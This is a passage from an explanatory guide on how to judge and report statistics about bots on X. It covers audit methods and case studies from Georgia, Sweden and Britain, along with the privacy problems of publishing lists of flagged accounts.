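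Raw agreement between coders is a poor measure when bots are rare. Suppose two coders label 1,000 accounts. Both call 20 of them bots and 940 human, and each coder calls a different 20 of the remaining 40 bots. They agree on 96% of the accounts, but on only 20 of the 60 that either of them called a bot. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Each coder calls 4% of accounts bots, so they would agree on 92.3% of accounts by chance (0.04² + 0.96²). Kappa is (0.960 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When kappa is this low, the researchers should discuss the disputed cases, clarify the rubric and have the coders label a fresh sample. A high kappa shows only that the coders apply the rules in the same way.

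The final step is to weight each stratum by its size and report error bars. In the invented audit below, the detector flagged 5,000 of 100,000 accounts, and coders labelled 1,000 accounts from across the range.

| Stratum | Accounts | Inspected | Bots found | Estimated bots in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 5,000 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 2,000 |
| **Just below the threshold** | 15,000 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 1,500 |
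| **Low scores** | 80,000 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 800 |

The estimated total is 4,300 bots, or 4.3% of the accounts, with a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point. Precision is 40%, give or take 6 points. Recall is 2,000 out of 4,300, or 47%, give or take 11 points. These margins cover only random sampling error, not the coders' mistakes.

If two coders each spend five minutes per account, the full audit takes about 170 hours of work, which is too much for a newsroom in the last days of a campaign. Inspecting 100 randomly chosen flagged accounts takes about 17 hours and measures precision to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a detector that is usually right from one that isn't, such as Botometer in the vaccine debate.

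Gallwitz and Kreil recommend ignoring any claim about how common bots are that comes without a list of accounts. Other researchers need the accounts to check the labels, but publishing such a list can do harm. Gallwitz and Kreil themselves estimate that publishing the vaccine list would have branded about 190,000 people and organisations as bots. Dunn and colleagues took a safer approach by giving the list privately to critics who wanted to check it.

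## Reading and reporting a claim about bots

Most people see bot research as a single number in a headline, often a day or two before a vote. They can't check the accounts themselves, but they can ask eight questions about the number.

1. What did the researchers count: automated accounts, false identities, or accounts acting together?
2. Which accounts did they examine, and how did they find them?
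3. Is the figure a share of accounts, posts or views, and what period does it cover?
4. Which detector did they use, and where did they set the threshold?
5. How often does the detector flag real people or miss bots in this kind of debate?
6. Did anyone check the verdicts against outside evidence?
7. Who paid for the work, and who gains from the result?
8. Can other people inspect the accounts?

The later answers depend on the earlier ones. For example, an error rate means little to someone who doesn't know what the detector was looking for. A funder with a stake in the findings can influence which elections get studied and which results get published, though that stake doesn't make a figure false.

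### Georgia: one reply in four

WSB-TV reported just before the 2026 midterms that accounts Cyabra classified as inauthentic had written as many as 1 in 4 replies on X during some periods of Georgia's race for governor. Such accounts are not necessarily automated, and a few busy ones could have written many of the replies.

Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* reports coordinated inauthentic activity in all six of the competitive races it analysed, concentrated in the replies to candidates. A figure for inauthentic activity in replies will therefore tend to be higher than one for all posts about a race.

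The one-in-four figure is also a peak, and a peak is high partly by chance. If inauthentic accounts wrote a steady 20% of replies and a company sampled 200 replies a day for 30 days, the highest daily figure would typically be about 26%. To judge a peak, readers need the average and the number of replies used to calculate the peak.

Cyabra's other figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable with this one. Cyabra's *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6–9% in Georgia's Senate race and 1–3% in the national conversation. Reporting a rise from 9% to 25% would mean comparing tweets about one race with replies during the worst periods of another. Zimmermann (2026), in *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds*, gives Cyabra's estimate that inauthentic accounts wrote 18.7% of X posts about five races on Election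 Day. That is a third kind of measurement, and the decimal place suggests more precision than is possible without knowing the error rates.

Some evidence about Cyabra's errors comes from Norway. In August 2025, a month before the general election, the company reported that 269 fake profiles were spreading criticism of the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It illustrated the report with 12 posts. According to Faktisk.no's *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM*, at least four of the 12 accounts belonged to real people posting as themselves. Two of them confirmed to the fact-checkers that they had written the posts. Cyabra did not respond to repeated questions about its method.

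Twelve examples are not a random sample, although a company would presumably choose clear cases. If the same proportion of the flagged replies in Georgia came from real people, the share of replies from inauthentic accounts would fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 6, not counting any inauthentic accounts that Cyabra missed.

Cyabra also found hundreds of accounts with signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another and responding to the same conversations. Real people also do both during a televised debate. If a candidate's post gets 600 replies at random times over ten minutes, about 98% of them will arrive within two seconds of another reply. The evidence of coordination would be much stronger if the same accounts kept appearing together on quiet days.

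The suspicious accounts in Georgia attacked both candidates. In its pre-election assessment, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency described a recurring pattern in which one hostile actor promotes contradictory messages to create division. The Georgian accounts would fit that pattern, but two groups of voters who each dislike the other's candidate would produce the same attacks.

Candidates can use such findings in their campaigns. In California's race for governor, Tom Steyer's campaign publicised a Cyabra analysis under the title *New report uncovers coordinated smear campaign involving more than 3,100 fake accounts*. The accounts were supposedly promoting Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra and had generated 1.3 million views, or about 420 per account. The campaign called the analysis independent. Steyer's use of it doesn't show that he paid for it, but voters should know who commissioned a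 report before they treat it as neutral.

The Georgia claim gives some reason to distrust the replies as a guide to public opinion, but it doesn't establish that a quarter of them were fake, let alone that software wrote them. The most useful missing fact is how many of the flagged replies came from real people. If a check of 100 randomly chosen flagged replies confirmed 90 as inauthentic, the reply sections would have been badly distorted, but if it confirmed only five, Cyabra would mostly have been counting real people during a heated week.

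### Sweden: 8,505 accounts in Benin

Alliance4Europe and Trollrensics, two organisations that investigate influence campaigns, published a report on X accounts just before Sweden's election on 13 September 2026. They identified 8,505 accounts based in Benin that matched a network they already knew, according to Internetua's *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів* (2026). Most followed only, or almost only, Swedish users. These users were mostly right-leaning, though some were on the left, according to Nordlund's *Tusentals trollkonton i Afrika försöker påverka valet* (2026).

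Journalists described these accounts in three ways. Nordlund called them troll accounts, Internetua called them a network of bots, and Euronews' *Thousands of suspicious accounts followed Swedish political voices, researchers say* (2026) called them suspicious. "Suspicious" is the safest description because either software or paid workers could have operated the accounts.

The two organisations had tracked the network in earlier elections. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa (2026), in *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*, explain how they studied it before Hungary's vote in April. They began with accounts already identified around the Dutch election of 2025 and mapped the accounts these followed and their followers. They then picked out the accounts that X located in Nigeria, collected the connections of 21 of them, and looked for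 the Hungarian accounts they followed most often. They also used X's location data to find where the followers of 21 Hungarian accounts were based.

This kind of search starts with suspect accounts and follows their connections, so it is good at finding more of a known network but can't estimate how common such accounts are. The Swedish figure of 8,505 is therefore a count with no matching total, and it can't be converted into a share of Swedish users.

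Some of the evidence is strong. Thousands of accounts located in a French-speaking West African country followed almost nobody but Swedes, which has few innocent explanations. In the Hungarian data, 20 of the 79 followers located in Hong Kong had never posted and had exactly the same biography, including a Chinese full stop.

Other signs are weaker. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa treat numbers at the end of a username as a clear indicator of mass-produced accounts, but X suggests such names by default, and both men Faktisk.no interviewed had one. The researchers also count all 1,770 followers located in parts of Africa and Asia as automated, though location alone can't show that an account is automated. They suspect that many followers who look like American Trump supporters belong to the Nigerian network too. Some probably do, but real Trump supporters might also choose to follow accounts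 that support Viktor Orbán.

Their figures don't always agree either. The number of followers shared by at least ten of the 21 Hungarian accounts is 155 in one table, 30 in the text and 131 when calculated from another table. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the researchers published so much detail. It doesn't undermine the main finding, but it is a reason to check the figures before quoting them.

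A reporter should attribute the estimate of at least 80,000 accounts to Van der Noordaa and keep it separate from the 8,505 accounts on the Swedish list. His estimate is more than nine times as large, and he based it on research in other countries, explaining that the team had run out of time to identify more accounts.

One way to support such an estimate is to run two independent searches and compare them. If one found 8,500 accounts, the other found 5,000, and 530 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 8,500 × 5,000 / 530, or about 80,000. But if both searches followed the same connections, they would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. False positives that appeared in only one search would make it too high.

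Internetua also reports that X had restricted, removed or suspended less than 1% of the accounts documented earlier. This is good evidence that the network survived publicity if the accounts really belong to it, but poor evidence about whether they do, since X may have ignored the reports or reviewed the accounts and disagreed. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the total number of accounts. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa wrote in April that X had begun suspending some of the 550 accounts found in the Netherlands. If the percentage refers to those 550, X had acted on at most five.

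Whether the network affected Swedish politics is a separate question. The researchers theorize that X's recommendation system treats a large following as a sign of popularity and shows the account to more people. To test this, researchers would need X to reveal whether the chosen accounts reached more Swedes than similar accounts did after the mass following began.

Voltsichina and van der Noordaa say that SIDN fonds and the Democracy and Media Foundation funded the project behind the Hungarian report, but nobody has established who paid for the accounts. Van der Noordaa thinks the money is probably Russian, while the Swedish report describes a commercial service open to any customer. The Psychological Defence Agency had said in May that the election was not a priority for Russia, according to a newspaper headline linked in Nordlund's article. All three views could be right, since a government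 can hire a cheap service for an election that isn't a priority. Establishing who paid would take payment records, because the accounts' location can't show it.

### Britain: ten accounts and 150 million views

Global Witness, a campaign group, looked for bots on X before the British general election of July 2024. It collected up to 500 tweets for each hashtag in a set about climate change and migration, then looked for accounts with at least three warning signs. One had to be very heavy tweeting, such as more than 200 tweets in a day or a lifetime average above 60 a day. The other signs were retweets making up more than 90% of an account's output, fewer than 1,000 followers, a username ending in a long string of numbers, and no photograph of the owner.

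Staff then checked the accounts by hand and removed any that seemed to belong to a real person. The remaining ten had posted more than 60,000 tweets since the election was called on 22 May, and Global Witness estimated that people had seen those tweets 150 million times.

This report answers more of the eight questions than the Georgia story does. It gives a definition, the warning signs with their thresholds, and four hashtags where Global Witness found nothing. Global Witness calls the accounts "bot-like" and acknowledges that outsiders often can't be sure. The report is good evidence that ten accounts posted at an extraordinary rate.

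Global Witness's evidence is less convincing about automation. The warning signs tend to appear together, because someone who wants to stay anonymous is likely to have no photograph, a default username and few followers. A retired party supporter who retweets all day could show every sign. The hand check therefore has to separate such people from bots, but Global Witness doesn't explain what counted as evidence of a real person or how many accounts the check removed. X's records of how the tweets were sent could change the conclusion. Posts sent by a script around the clock would support the claim that the accounts were bots, while posts typed on a phone with a break every night would point to a person.

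The political balance of the ten accounts partly reflects how Global Witness found them. It added the hashtag #labourlosing to its search after noticing that accounts on an early shortlist often used it. Five of the ten came from that hashtag, and all five promoted the right-wing party Reform UK. Adding a hashtag popular with another party might have produced a different mix. Global Witness says it has no evidence that any party was paying for or using bots.

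The 150 million views average about 2,500 per tweet, which is a lot for accounts that mostly retweet and may have few followers. X displays the original post's view count on a retweet. If Global Witness used those counts, it included people who saw the original post but never saw the bots' retweets. A retweet of a politician's post with 100,000 views might have added only 50 of them. Global Witness doesn't explain how it made the estimate, so the number of tweets is much safer to quote than the number of views. The organization also campaigns for platforms to do more against manipulation, which is another reason to look carefully at its most dramatic figure.

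### What a study should publish

The 2025 checklist by Cresci and colleagues covers ten steps of a study, from its design to its publicity. They intend it for reviewers as well as authors, and not every item applies to every study. For a published bot figure, the most important items are:

- a clear definition of the bots in question, with an explanation of how other definitions would change the result
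- a full description of the data, including known biases and anything out of date
- the rules for labelling accounts and an account of how people applied them
- results at several thresholds
- a hand check of some of the detector's verdicts, with the criteria used
- the study's limitations, and conclusions no broader than the results allow
- the code, the training and test data, and the accounts examined with the detector's verdict on each

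Global Witness partly meets the first item and describes its data well, but it gives no results for other thresholds. Readers therefore can't tell whether lowering the limit from 200 tweets a day to 100 would have left the list at ten accounts or expanded it to, say, 30. Cyabra's Norwegian report did worse. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, an adviser at Norway's defence research institute, told Faktisk.no that the report shared neither its methods nor its criteria for a bot, so nobody could verify the findings.

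A newsroom should also ask about funding and the detector's expected precision at a realistic base rate, since the checklist covers neither. Funding matters more for a claim from a company or campaign group than for most academic studies. Without the expected precision, even a well-documented detector can mislead.

### Sharing the accounts without exposing people

The last item on the checklist is the hardest to follow, because a list of accounts may include real people. Even if 99% of the 8,505 accounts in Benin belong to the network, publishing their names would wrongly accuse about 85 people. During a protest, a government could also use such a list to find its critics or to dismiss them.

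In the Norwegian case, Cyabra had hidden the names on its 12 screenshots, but each image linked directly to the post. The links exposed people whom Cyabra had wrongly called fake, but also allowed Faktisk.no to find them and correct the record. Even without links, hiding a name offers little protection if the report quotes the post, because anyone can search for the words.

Readers may also misunderstand why an account is on a list. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa list the usernames of the 21 Hungarian accounts that the network followed. They mostly describe these as targets or beneficiaries, but one caption calls them "Hungarian CIB Accounts" (CIB stands for coordinated inauthentic behaviour). Someone skimming the tables could easily take all 21 for members of the network, even though people can't choose who follows them.

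Cresci and colleagues accept that privacy can prevent researchers from sharing their data. They want researchers who can't share to describe the data in detail and explain how to obtain them. Others can then repeat the method, but they can't check the original verdicts on the accounts. Global Witness kept the usernames out of its report and gave the list to X, which did not respond. This protected the accounts' owners, but it meant that the only outsider able to check the findings was X, whose own reputation was at stake.

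A better default is to share the full list privately with outside researchers, as Dunn and colleagues did with their vaccine data, and to publish the error rate they find. Researchers should name an account publicly only if they have strong evidence about that account and the public has a good reason to know, as with a foreign operation posing as a local news page. They should contact the owner first, state exactly what they are alleging, and correct mistakes as prominently as they made the accusation. People should also be able to ask whether they are on an unpublished list. These precautions take time, but a newspaper can report a percentage before an election without naming anyone.

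### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a company's software flags the accounts behind 30% of a random sample of X posts about a protest, and an editor writes the headline "Bots wrote 30% of posts about Saturday's protest". Reporters then check 100 randomly chosen posts from the flagged accounts and judge that 40 came from automated accounts. That reduces the estimate to 12% of all posts, or 9–15% after allowing for the small sample. Nobody has checked the unflagged accounts, so there may be more bots among them. A fairer headline would be "Probable bots wrote an estimated 9–15% of X posts about Saturday's protest, and possibly more".
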